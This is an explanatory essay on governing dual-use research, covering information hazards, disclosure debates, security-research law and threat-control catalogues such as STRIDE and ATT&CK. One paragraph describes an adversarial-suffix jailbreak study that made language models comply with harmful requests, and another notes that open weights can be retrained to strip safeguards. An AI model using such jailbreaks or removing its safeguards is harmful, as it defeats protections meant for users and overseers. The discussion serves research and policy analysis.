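# Governing dual-use research and matching threats with controls

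## Dual-use research, threats and controls explained

Dual-use research produces results that can be used both to protect and to harm. A virologist who works out how a virus could escape a vaccine helps vaccine makers prepare, but also helps anyone who wants such a virus. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser can report it to the maker or use it to break into computers. Engineers who test whether an AI model can plan a cyberattack learn which safeguards the model needs, but also how to make it produce the plan. Governments, funders, journals, companies and researchers disagree about who should decide what happens to such work, and they have reached different answers in biosecurity (protection against the deliberate misuse of biology), cybersecurity and AI safety.

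### Two senses of "dual use"

In arms control, "dual-use" goods are those with both civilian and military applications, such as a machine tool that can shape turbine blades or missile parts. In research, the term contrasts beneficial with harmful purposes. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018), the proceedings of an international workshop in Zagreb, traces this second sense to a 2004 US National Research Council report on biotechnology and terrorism. Military work can be protective, as when an army laboratory develops a plague vaccine, and a civilian can do harm, for example by poisoning people with a stolen culture. Confusion persists partly because governments now apply laws written for the military sense, especially export controls, to research that is dual-use in the second sense.

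In one case from the workshop, researchers built infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of the virus in smallpox vaccines, so the work had a medical rationale. But the result was dangerous whatever the researchers intended. It showed that somebody might build smallpox the same way, without access to the only known stocks, which are in two secure laboratories in Russia and the United States.

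Taken literally, the definition covers much ordinary biology, so governments regulate a narrower set of research. US officials long used the label "dual use research of concern" (DURC) for life sciences research that people could readily misuse to do serious harm. Since July 2026 they have barred federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. That name is disputed. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, point out that "gain-of-function" also describes routine laboratory techniques for studying what a gene does.

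### Four things to govern

The horsepox work involved several decisions that are easy to confuse: whether to build the virus, whether to publish the method, who may receive samples, and which customers may use the ability to make a poxvirus from ordered parts. The last decision may fall to a company that sells synthetic DNA. Research, publication, sharing materials and using the resulting capability can each have their own rules, and a government can sensibly permit one while restricting another.

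The same division applies outside biology. A researcher can search for a software flaw without publishing it, publish a description without handing over working attack code, or give the code to a company that wants to test its defences. In AI, the equivalent of sending a sample is releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers.

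Each target puts different people in charge. At the Zagreb workshop, Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison described a research "life cycle" that runs from planning and funding through experiments to publication and products. Funders can refuse money early on, and laboratories can change an experiment's design or restrict who works on it. Patent owners, who are often overlooked in such discussions, can write conditions into every licence. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization, which publishes several journals, called publication the last chance to catch a problem and argued that a problem first noticed then has already been missed by everyone involved earlier. Other participants added that researchers increasingly post papers online before journal review, which makes this last check less effective.

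Some rules apply to several of the four targets at once. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires a team whose project might become DGOF research to write a risk mitigation plan, with safeguards for laboratory access, technology transfers and notifying journals.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and controls

Most of the remaining terms come from risk management. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes definitions that many security teams use, and the example of a wooden house is enough to illustrate them.

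A threat is a described way in which someone or something could cause harm, such as a faulty heater setting the curtains alight or an arsonist arriving with petrol. Threats need not be malicious. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* includes human error, equipment failure and natural disasters among the threats to computer systems, along with attacks. A vulnerability is a condition that lets a threat cause harm, so harm requires both. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) gives the flammability of a wooden building as one example of a vulnerability.

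A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a threat. Preventive controls, such as replacing a faulty heater, act before the event. Detective controls, such as smoke alarms, give warning. Corrective controls, such as sprinklers, reduce the damage once something has gone wrong. NIST also lists deterrent controls, which discourage an attacker, and compensating controls, which make up for a weakness in another control.

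Professions use the word "control" differently. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) notes that, for a financial manager, "internal controls" are tools for keeping a whole programme on course. In AI safety, "AI control" is a research programme on safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to defeat them. Here, "control" means any safeguard, such as a vaccine, a software patch, a locked freezer, a licence condition or a filter on a chatbot's answers. "Mitigation" and "safeguard" mean the same thing.

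Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. NIST's formula for exposure to a risk makes the idea concrete:

exposure = probability of the event × loss if it happens

Suppose the house has a 1% chance of a serious fire each year, and a fire would cost $300,000. The exposure is $3,000 a year. A new heater halves the probability, and a sprinkler caps the loss at $60,000. The residual risk is then 0.5% of $60,000, or $300 a year, which the owner may decide to accept or insure. If someone shuts off the sprinkler's water supply, the residual risk rises to $1,500 a year, even though the owner's list of safety measures hasn't changed. One of the definitions on NIST's *residual risk* page covers this case by referring to the risk left after the responses have been "documented and performed".

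A threat catalogue is an organised list of threats, attack techniques or risks. A widely used one is ATT&CK, in which the US non-profit MITRE records methods that real attackers have used against computer systems. A catalogue's coverage is the share of its threats that have at least one control attached. Coverage is easy to count and residual risk is hard to measure, so people may be tempted to report coverage as if it were residual risk. But a catalogue can reach 100% coverage even if nobody has installed the controls or the controls do not work.

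The comparison with a house is limited because an electrical fault does not change when the owner fits an alarm, while an arsonist may change plans. NIST calls this threat shifting. Adversaries who notice a safeguard respond by waiting, choosing an easier target, spending more resources or switching to another method. A control can therefore stop the threat it was built for but reduce the total risk much less than the owner hoped. All three fields face intelligent opponents, so the effect of a control depends partly on how they respond.

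### Information hazards

Describing a threat can itself create risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set aside false information, which can also do damage, because he saw harm from true information as the more uncomfortable case.

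Bostrom distinguished several forms of dangerous content. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that fission could power a bomb might be all the guidance a capable team needs, and rivals who see a demonstration that something works learn that their effort will not be wasted. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to material that is already public.

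The attention hazard is the one that applies most directly to threat catalogues, and it exists even when a list "contains nothing new", as its defenders often say. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, most of them impractical, and an attacker has to find the few that would work. A defender who studies the field and publishes the worst weaknesses has done part of that search for the attacker, and better analysis helps the attacker more. By the same reasoning, a ranked list is more hazardous than an unranked one, and an entry marked "no known control" may be the most useful line in the document to both defenders and attackers.

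This does not settle whether anyone should publish. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm, but did not try to measure how often it does or to weigh the harm against the benefits. Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

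The forum posts that Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, has summarised include arguments on both sides. One author treats the value of a public statement about a catastrophic risk as a subtraction:

V = ΔI − ΔIH

Here ΔI is the gain in the chance of survival from better preparation, and ΔIH is the increase in the chance of catastrophe from what bad actors learn. The author thinks that discussing risks in general terms usually does more good than harm, since defenders need the whole list of risks, while an attacker needs only one and can probably find it already. The reply is that many attackers are not very resourceful. An ordinary criminal may never think of a method that seems obvious to an expert, yet may copy it from a newspaper. Nonlinear mentions the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had been feasible for years before publicity set off a run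 of cases. Disclosure is also hard to reverse, which is a reason for caution when the two terms look close. The formula states the disagreement clearly, but nobody in the exchange has numbers for it.

### The pairing rule and its two meanings

One response to the hazard is the pairing rule, the principle that every threat described should come with at least one control or an explicit statement that none is known. The name is not standard, but the practice is familiar, and people who favour it may mean either of two quite different things.

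The rule can be a completeness check, meant to ensure that nobody identifies a threat and then forgets to deal with it. Corporate risk registers work this way. NIST recommends that an organisation record a response next to each risk in the register. The organisation can mitigate the risk, avoid it, transfer part of it to someone else (such as an insurer) or accept it. Because acceptance counts as a response, a completed row shows that somebody considered the risk and made a decision, but not necessarily that a defence is in place.

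The rule can also apply to publication, forbidding anyone to publicise a threat before a defence exists. Nonlinear quotes the version common in computer security, that researchers should not publicise a vulnerability until there is a fix. On this reading, researchers who know of no control for a threat should not publicise it, even if they admit that they know of none.

The two meanings conflict only when a threat has no good control. An author who wants completeness then describes the threat prominently so that someone will work on it, while an author who follows the publication rule leaves it out. An organisation can try to satisfy both by keeping a full list for insiders and publishing a shorter one, but it then has to decide who counts as an insider, and outsiders who might have found the missing defence never see the problem.

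Neither version requires one control per threat. A single measure, such as keeping a system off the internet, may block dozens of attacks, and one serious threat may need several controls. NIST warns against matching threats one-to-one with vulnerabilities, because the numbers soon become unmanageable and people start choosing how finely to describe each threat to suit the matching. The warning also applies to controls, since an author under pressure to fill every row can merge threats that lack a control into broader ones that have one.

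### How quickly a defence can arrive

The publication rule costs little when the wait is short. How long it lasts depends heavily on the field.

| Case | Typical defence | Time to make it | Time to distribute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen experiment | Vaccine or drug | Under a year at best, often many years | Months to years |
| Software flaw | Patch from the maker | Often days or weeks | Minutes to send, sometimes years until the last user installs it |
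| Dangerous AI capability, model on the developer's servers | Filter, retraining or withdrawal of the model | Hours to months | Almost at once, for every user |
| Dangerous AI capability, weights already public | Safeguards outside the model | Depends on the field under threat | Depends on the same field; nobody can recall the copies |

Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the genome of the virus, which was a record for vaccine development. A year later, most people in low-income countries had still not had a dose. By contrast, a software maker can sometimes write and send out a fix in an afternoon. Users remain exposed during the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation, when attackers can study the fix to learn what it repairs.

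Threats from AI can be quick or slow to fix. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's behaviour for everybody overnight, although determined users may find a way round the new filter. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer do this, and protection has to come from others, such as software makers who patch the flaws the model can find or DNA suppliers who screen their orders. A biological threat from an open model is as slow to defend against as any other biological threat. Waiting for a fix before publishing may therefore delay software research by a few weeks but biology research almost permanently.

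### Five views and three questions of fact

People who work on these problems hold five broad views on how to govern dual-use research. Advocates of open publication trust that the many readers who build defences will outpace the few who attack. Supporters of the pairing rule want each threat published with its control, or held back until there is one. A third group would have reviewers examine the riskiest projects before they begin and forbid some outright. A fourth would give the most dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. A fifth would leave the judgement to researchers and their laboratories, arguing that outsiders rarely understand the work well enough to make it.

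Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on three questions that evidence can address. The first is whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. If it does, the case for openness is strong and most restrictions are serious mistakes. The second is whether the controls listed for each threat actually reduce it. If they don't, pairing threats with controls offers little more than reassurance. The third is whether reviewers can recognise dangerous research in advance. Prior review depends on this, and where reviewers fail, the arguments for monitoring who uses a capability, or for trusting the people closest to the work, become harder to dismiss.

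## The case for open publication

Advocates of open publication want researchers to publish full descriptions of threats, including how an attack works, where anyone at risk can read them. London locksmiths argued over whether to do this in the 1850s, and computer security researchers took up the argument again in the 1990s.

### The locksmiths' dispute

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened a lock made by Chubb, a celebrated English firm, in 25 minutes. He then accepted a challenge from Bramah, another famous maker, which had for years displayed a padlock in its shop window and promised 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it after 51 hours of work spread over sixteen days and collected the money.

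In 1853, Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* printed a complete method for picking tumbler locks, with drawings of the tools. Most good English locks of the time contained tumblers, small plates that block the bolt until the key lifts each one to the right height. A picker could hang a weight on a lever to press steadily on the bolt, which made one tumbler bind. The picker raised that tumbler with a second tool until it came free, then felt for the next one. When the last tumbler reached its height, the bolt slid back.

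Many people thought that discussing lock-picking openly taught burglary. Hobbs and Dodd replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and had known about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. Lock owners were the ones who didn't know. Newspaper readers had worried in the same way about reports on how dairies adulterated London milk, but milkmen already knew the tricks, and the reports only taught customers to be careful.

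Chubb responded by adding teeth and notches that jammed the lock when anyone pressed steadily on the bolt, and it brought out at least three improved designs. Bramah examined its defeated padlock, found it inferior in three respects to the ones it was then selling, and offered another 200 guineas so that it could watch someone try again. Hobbs was hardly a neutral witness, since he had locks of his own to promote. The book documents improvements to locks but does not show that burglaries fell.

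A contemporary critic, George Price, complained in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England". Price added that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the technique nearly twenty years earlier, though fortunately few people had noticed. Defenders of publication could argue that the method was never really secret, since any burglar with access to a library could have learned it. But if few people had read about it, the publicity may have done the damage. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

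### The full-disclosure movement

Early computer security relied on secrecy. Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, a monthly security newsletter, recalled that people who found a flaw used to tell the product's maker privately and wait for a fix. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, a clearinghouse that checked reports, alerted makers and published the details only once a fix existed. Makers therefore had no reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Some companies threatened researchers who wanted to publish. Frustrated researchers began posting full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice that became known as full disclosure.

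Schneier was answering Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, who had called the practice "information anarchy". Culp listed Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that exploited flaws researchers had already demonstrated. Schneier accepted that attackers read the mailing lists, but thought publication did more good than harm.

One reason to publish a flaw is that attackers often know about it already. Criminals may have been sharing it for months before a researcher finds it, and in that case withholding it keeps it only from people who would have used it for defence.

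People can protect themselves only against threats they know about. A company that learns of a flaw in its web server can switch off the affected feature or move to another product, even before a fix exists. If the maker keeps the flaw secret, its customers unknowingly keep making decisions with poor information.

Publicity also gets flaws fixed. Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) argues that because a break-in mostly harms the customer, the maker treats a flaw as a public relations problem and spends money on it when the publicity gets bad enough. According to Schneier, companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, and called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details. Companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details.

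Finally, outsiders cannot check a secret claim. Demonstration code shows whether a flaw is real, and afterwards whether the patch has closed it. In 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a weakness in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution. Intel maintained that the system was secure, and buyers had to decide whom to believe. Checking also catches exaggerated reports of flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, examined five flaws identified by Anthropic's Mythos model and found only one valid, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from Disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers.

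Schneier combines these points in what he calls the window of exposure, which is the area under a graph of a flaw's danger over time. The aim is to make this area as small as possible. In an example with invented numbers, over 100 weeks, a secret flaw causes 2 units of danger a week, a published flaw 20, and a patched flaw 1, because some users never install the patch.

| Course of events | Calculation | Total danger |
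|---|---|---|
| Secret, never fixed | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| Published, fixed after 4 weeks | 4 × 20 + 96 × 1 | 176 |
| Secret, fixed after 10 weeks | 10 × 2 + 90 × 1 | 110 |

Publishing a flaw is better than leaving it secret and unfixed, but keeping it secret while the maker promptly fixes it is better still. Schneier concedes that the argument for secrecy would be strong if companies treated every unfixed flaw as urgent. His case for publication rests on his observation that they didn't. His account of the 1990s is convincing, though he gives no counts of attacks prevented or caused.

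The threat of publication may also be enough. The blog Shostack + Friends argued in *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) that companies act because of the threat of disclosure and its effect on their customers. By 2007, giving the maker a head start had become normal practice, and Schneier agreed that it was a good idea. But he thought it worked only because companies knew that researchers could publish everything if companies ignored them.

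### Open results in biology and AI

Biologists have similar reasons to publish. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online. The sequence was a data hazard in Bostrom's terms, yet laboratories abroad used it to design tests within days, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health used it to design a vaccine. Waiting for physical samples would have delayed this work.

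The case for open publication is harder to make for surveillance. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked journals to leave out the details, then accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Supporters argued that health agencies needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in poultry. Knowing them helps only if somebody sequences samples from farms quickly enough to act, and if the mutations have the same effect in other strains. Publishing the method also lets other laboratories repeat the experiment and check whether a frightening result is correct. Without that check, governments might spend years preparing for the wrong virus.

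Advocates of openness in AI want outsiders to be able to test companies' safety claims. Andy Zou and colleagues did this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used open models, whose weights anyone can download, to compute strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests. Some of the same strings also worked on closed chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Because the team published its code, other researchers could check whether a company had fixed the weakness or only blocked the published examples. But attackers can also download an open model and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

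Closed systems are harder to check. *Policy Pulse* noted in September 2026 that OpenAI and Google were giving their most advanced cyber capabilities only to vetted users, and that neither had published its vetting criteria. It argued that such programmes shut out independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

### Legal protection for researchers

Open publication depends on outsiders being free to look for flaws, and the law often discourages them. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the UK Computer Misuse Act both make unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, argue that such laws fail to separate malicious hacking from good-faith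 testing. In a study discussed by Lawfare, the legal worry researchers mentioned most often was companies' terms of service, followed by the CFAA and the DMCA. One researcher pointed out that terms of service will not stop real adversaries from attacking.

The US only partly protects good-faith security researchers. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases over such research, but companies can still sue, and later officials can change the policy. The DMCA exemption for good-faith security research lasts only three years at a time. Until 2021 researchers lost the exemption if they violated any other law. The new wording, which the security company Rapid7 (2021) welcomed, only reminds them that other laws may still apply. Four petitioners sought another renewal in 2026, and *Policy Pulse* expected it to go through because nobody had filed an objection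 by early September.

Researchers who use AI face a further uncertainty. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), also from Disclose.io, examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help. The bills regulate developers rather than researchers, but one from Michigan would require developers to plan for any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious company might respond by blocking legitimate testing as well.

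British ministers promised in December 2025 to give researchers a statutory defence they could rely on in court. In February 2026, two opposition MPs proposed clauses that would have required the government to review the Computer Misuse Act. The MPs withdrew the clauses after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. The government announced its own reform in May, as part of a National Security Bill.

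That reform may be very narrow. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published by The Record, cites people briefed on the plans who said the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. It would apply only to British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold. Researchers would have to stop once they found a flaw, before confirming it was real, although system owners usually demand proof before they act. Officials reportedly fear that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

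Members of the House of Lords from several parties then proposed another clause, Amendment 164 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require the government to report within 12 months on whether researchers need a defence, and to consider how other countries handle the problem. Like the earlier clause, it would not create a defence itself. *Policy Pulse* reported that the committee had not reached the amendment by 3 September and had one sitting left. *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) describes a new Portuguese cybersecurity law that goes further by protecting good-faith researchers.

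### Threats that readers cannot defend against

The main objection to open publication is that readers cannot defend themselves against some threats. The owner of a bad lock can replace it, but people cannot make themselves immune to an altered virus for which no vaccine exists. In the example above, a published flaw that nobody can fix would cause 2,000 units of danger over the 100 weeks, compared with 200 if it stayed secret.

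Even strong advocates make exceptions for this reason. Schneier opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that people cannot easily repair, such as air traffic control, and considered it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. Hobbs and Dodd left out one way to copy the key of a new lock, explaining in a footnote that it was "not advisable to publish" it.

Advocates reply that secrecy rarely lasts, and AI has strengthened their case in software. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), wrote in April that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that the kernel's documentation now advises developers to treat flaws found with AI as public, because several researchers tend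 to find them at once. According to Tom's Hardware, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told developers that handling such reports on a private list wastes everyone's time.

Secrecy can also fail when a fix is published. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Jeff Kaufman describes how a Linux developer released a patch openly but told only a closed group why it mattered. An outsider noticed the change, worked out what it meant and published the explanation.

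These cases are good evidence about popular open-source software, where anyone can run the same AI tools on the same code, but weaker evidence about biology, where repeating an experiment takes a laboratory, skill and often months of work. Secrecy has sometimes held in software too. According to Schneier's March 2002 newsletter, Finnish researchers found serious flaws in SNMP, a system for managing network equipment, in October 2001 and kept them quiet for months while CERT contacted the many affected manufacturers.

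A temporary secret can still be worth keeping. If the unfixable flaw in the example leaked after 50 weeks, the total danger would be 1,100 units, compared with 2,000 if it were published at once. Advocates of publishing a threat that has no defence therefore have to show both that the secret would eventually come out and that publication would bring a defence sooner.

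## The case for listing a control with every threat

Supporters of the pairing rule also want to publish threats, provided each is listed with a control or an explicit "none known". Security organisations have built paired catalogues for decades, mostly for software and more recently for AI.

### What the second column adds

A bare list of threats can save an attacker much of the search for a method that works, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A defender who reads the same list learns what to worry about but not what to do. For example, a hospital's IT manager can do little with only the fact that intruders often steal passwords from the memory of Windows computers. If the entry adds that Windows can isolate stored passwords from the rest of the system, the manager can switch on that feature the same day.

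Pairing threats with controls also helps people decide which controls are worth paying for. *Cyber Resiliency Approaches and Controls to Mitigate Adversary Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2021) describes engineers who must explain how an extra control would help, or why they left out a standard one. Without a reference that ties controls to attacks, these engineers tend to adopt a "compliance mindset" and follow the standard list instead of managing risk.

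Listing the defences against each threat also shows which threats have none, so a research funder or a security company can see where a new defence is most needed. A list of threats alone doesn't distinguish a threat with five good defences from one with none.

Attackers can also read the controls column and learn which defences to expect and which threats have no control listed. Pairing threats with controls therefore doesn't remove the hazard of publishing a list. Supporters can reply that defenders gain more from the added column than attackers do, because attackers would probe a target's defences anyway. This reply is convincing for methods that attackers already use, but less so for methods they have never thought of.

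### Common Criteria: a written reason for every link

The strictest version of the rule comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Under Common Criteria (2022), a security specification starts by defining the problem. The definition can include threats, the policies of the organisation that will use the product, and assumptions about the product's surroundings. It must describe each threat as an agent performing a harmful action on something of value. The agent may be a hacker, an ordinary user, a computer process or an accident.

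The author then writes security objectives, some for the product and some for its surroundings, and links them to the problem in both directions:

- Every threat, policy and assumption must have at least one objective that addresses it. This check finds threats that the author has forgotten.
- Every objective must trace back to at least one threat, policy or assumption. This check finds what the standard calls "spurious" objectives, which cost money without solving any stated problem.

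Besides marking the links, the author must justify them in writing by showing that a threat is countered if the product and its surroundings achieve all the objectives linked to it. In the standard's example, the threat is that someone reads confidential information on its way from A to B. The objective is that the product keeps everything sent between A and B confidential, so the justification takes one line. Other cases need a longer argument because several objectives may counter a threat only in combination. To protect the data on a stolen laptop, for instance, the disk must be encrypted and the owner must have kept the password away from the laptop.

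"Countering" a threat here can mean removing it (for example, by moving the valuable data somewhere the attacker can't reach), making an attack harder or less likely, or limiting the attack's effects with backups, early detection or insurance. A product can therefore counter every threat on its list and still suffer successful attacks.

The standard's guarantee is also conditional. The author translates the objectives for the product into detailed requirements, again with links and justifications, and evaluators check the product against them. If the product meets its requirements and the surroundings meet their objectives, the stated problem is solved. But the standard does not cover how the author arrived at the list of threats, and evaluators treat the assumptions as true without testing them. One of the standard's sample assumptions is that users will not write down their passwords. A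 manufacturer could leave out an awkward threat, or assume it will not arise, and still show complete coverage. Evaluators may notice an unrealistic assumption, but the method cannot guarantee that the original list was sound.

### STRIDE: six types of threat

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, helps engineers draw up that list. Its name is an acronym for six types of threat, each of which violates a property a secure system should have. The controls in the last column are common examples.

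| Threat | What the attacker does | Property violated | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | Authentication | Login with a second factor |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity | Digital signatures |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Non-repudiation | Logs that users cannot edit |
| Information disclosure | Sees data without permission | Confidentiality | Encryption |
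| Denial of service | Overwhelms the system | Availability | Limits on requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers the attacker should not have | Authorisation | Permission checks on every action |

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, explains how to apply the method. Engineers draw a diagram of the system with four kinds of element: processes, data stores, data flows, and the people or outside systems that interact with it. They also mark trust boundaries, the lines between parts of the system they trust and parts they don't. Then they check each element for the threats that apply to it. All six threats apply to a process. Tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, while spoofing and repudiation apply to people and outside systems. A system with three flows, three stores, one process and one group of users therefore has 9 + 9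 + 6 + 2 = 26 possible threats to consider.

Hernan and colleagues analyze a fictional company that collects accounting files from its sales staff over the internet. Going through each element of the system turns up problems the company never mentioned. A rival could block the collection server on the last day of the quarter, when the delay would hurt most, and a salesperson could overwrite a suspicious sale and later deny it. Engineers who skip this exercise will find only the threats they happen to think of.

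However, STRIDE's pairing is very general. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, a training page, lists the six properties as "security controls", but "confidentiality" is a goal, and engineers still have to choose a measure that achieves it. The method also handles combined systems badly. Hernan and colleagues admit that they cannot prove a system secure even after dealing with every threat to every component, because new threats often appear when people join systems. A program designed for an office network may be safe there but vulnerable once someone connects it to the internet.

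### IT-Grundschutz: cross-reference tables

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes IT-Grundschutz (roughly "basic IT protection"), a set of modules that list security requirements for common things such as office rooms, file servers and Windows computers. The BSI has already analysed the risks for ordinary levels of protection, so most users don't have to.

The modules are based on a list of 47 "elementary threats", which the BSI condensed from a much larger set of specific threats. They range from fire and water to espionage, blackmail and staff shortages. The list shows which of confidentiality, integrity and availability each threat directly affects. Fire, for example, is listed as a threat only to availability, even though firefighters might see confidential papers while recovering them.

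Cross-reference tables, which the BSI has also published in English as *Cross-Reference Table for Elementary Threats of the IT-Grundschutz Compendium Edition 2022* (2023), connect the requirements to these threats. The requirements of a module form the rows, the elementary threats form the columns, and a mark shows that a requirement helps against a threat. A reader can look along a row to see why a requirement exists, or down a column to find every requirement that addresses a threat. If a company cannot afford to meet a requirement, the row for that requirement shows which threats will become more serious.

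The BSI also deliberately left out threats that mainly describe a missing control. Its list includes "data loss", for example, but not "no backups". Otherwise, an author could pair "no backups" with "make backups", fill a whole table this way, and appear to have good coverage while learning nothing about what might go wrong.

Ready-made tables work only for situations their authors foresaw. Users must do their own risk analysis for anything that needs a high level of protection, fits no module, or is used in an unusual setting. The BSI gives the example of a fictional energy company that administers smart meters. No module covers this task, so the company has to check it against all 47 threats. At a fictional manufacturer, a brainstorming session turned up more specific dangers, such as visitors or employees' relatives tampering with equipment. The BSI asks users to report any general threat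 missing from its list.

The scheme is now moving to a machine-readable format called Grundschutz++. Puppe reports in *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++* that the BSI released the new catalogue on 1 January 2026 and that the older version remains valid until the end of 2028. A machine-readable catalogue lets an organisation manage its requirements with software instead of copying them out of PDF files.

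### ATT&CK and D3FEND: starting from real attacks

ATT&CK, MITRE's record of real attacks, sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (goals such as stealing passwords) and techniques (ways of reaching those goals). MITRE (2018) called it a common taxonomy "for both offense and defense". Testers use it to imitate real intruders, while defenders use it to decide what to block or watch for. A technique's page lists the mitigations that may prevent it, and readers can also look up a mitigation to find the techniques it may prevent.

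ATT&CK also contains an example of an explicit "none known" entry. MITRE's *Mitigation Limited or Not Effective* (2020) covers six techniques that attackers use against industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. These techniques rely on ordinary features of the system, so preventive controls do not work well against them. An intruder who reaches an operator's screen can use the same buttons as the operator. Blocking screenshots might mean disabling functions that other critical programs need. For two of the techniques, MITRE recommends controls on the steps an attacker would have to take first.

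MITRE files the notice among its mitigations, with an identification number like any other. A program that treats every technique with at least one mitigation as covered would therefore count all six, although the mitigation listed for them is a statement that prevention doesn't work well.

MITRE's D3FEND is a catalogue of defensive techniques, which it links to attacks through the digital objects that both involve. MITRE's *Digital Artifact* defines such an object as anything that carries information in or for a digital computer system, such as a file or an email. A phishing attack produces an email, and a filter that checks the sender's reputation analyses one, so D3FEND can suggest the filter as a possible defence against phishing even if no analyst has paired the two.

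Linking attacks to defences indirectly, through the objects they both touch, saves a lot of work. With 200 attack techniques and 200 defences, analysts would have to consider 40,000 possible pairs. If they describe only the objects that each attack or defence touches, they need 400 descriptions. However, a shared object is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attack. A spelling checker analyses emails, for example, but it won't stop a phishing attack. MITRE labels these relationships "inferred", and a user still has to check whether a suggested defence would work.

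### How analysts match controls to techniques

Many organisations already follow a catalogue of controls and want to know which attacks those controls address. The most widely used catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, is a very long list of security and privacy controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, found that large frameworks of this kind were not linked to the techniques in ATT&CK, so it developed a four-step method to connect them.

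1. Analysts choose a mitigation in ATT&CK and study what it is meant to prevent. One example is "credential access protection", a class of measures that stop intruders from obtaining passwords.
2. They examine each technique that the mitigation addresses. One of these is "OS credential dumping", in which an intruder copies passwords out of the operating system.
3. They search the control catalogue for controls that serve the purpose of the mitigation and are relevant to the technique.
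4. They review the candidates and record the final links. For credential dumping they settled on six NIST controls, including access enforcement, vulnerability scanning and system monitoring.

The resulting NIST mapping contains over 6,300 links, according to MITRE. That number is a poor measure of the strength of the defences, because it depends on how finely the catalogues divide threats and controls. For example, ATT&CK has a separate entry for stealing passwords from one particular Windows process. Analysts linked it to the same six controls as the broader entry, which raised the count from six links to twelve but added no defences.

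*Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) describes a similar mapping for cloud computing, which the Center published in January 2026. It connects more than 200 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to ATT&CK through more than 900 links, or about four and a half per control. Some controls help against many more techniques than average. Automated security testing of applications, for example, can help against up to 20, including attacks that hide malicious code in software that other programs depend on.

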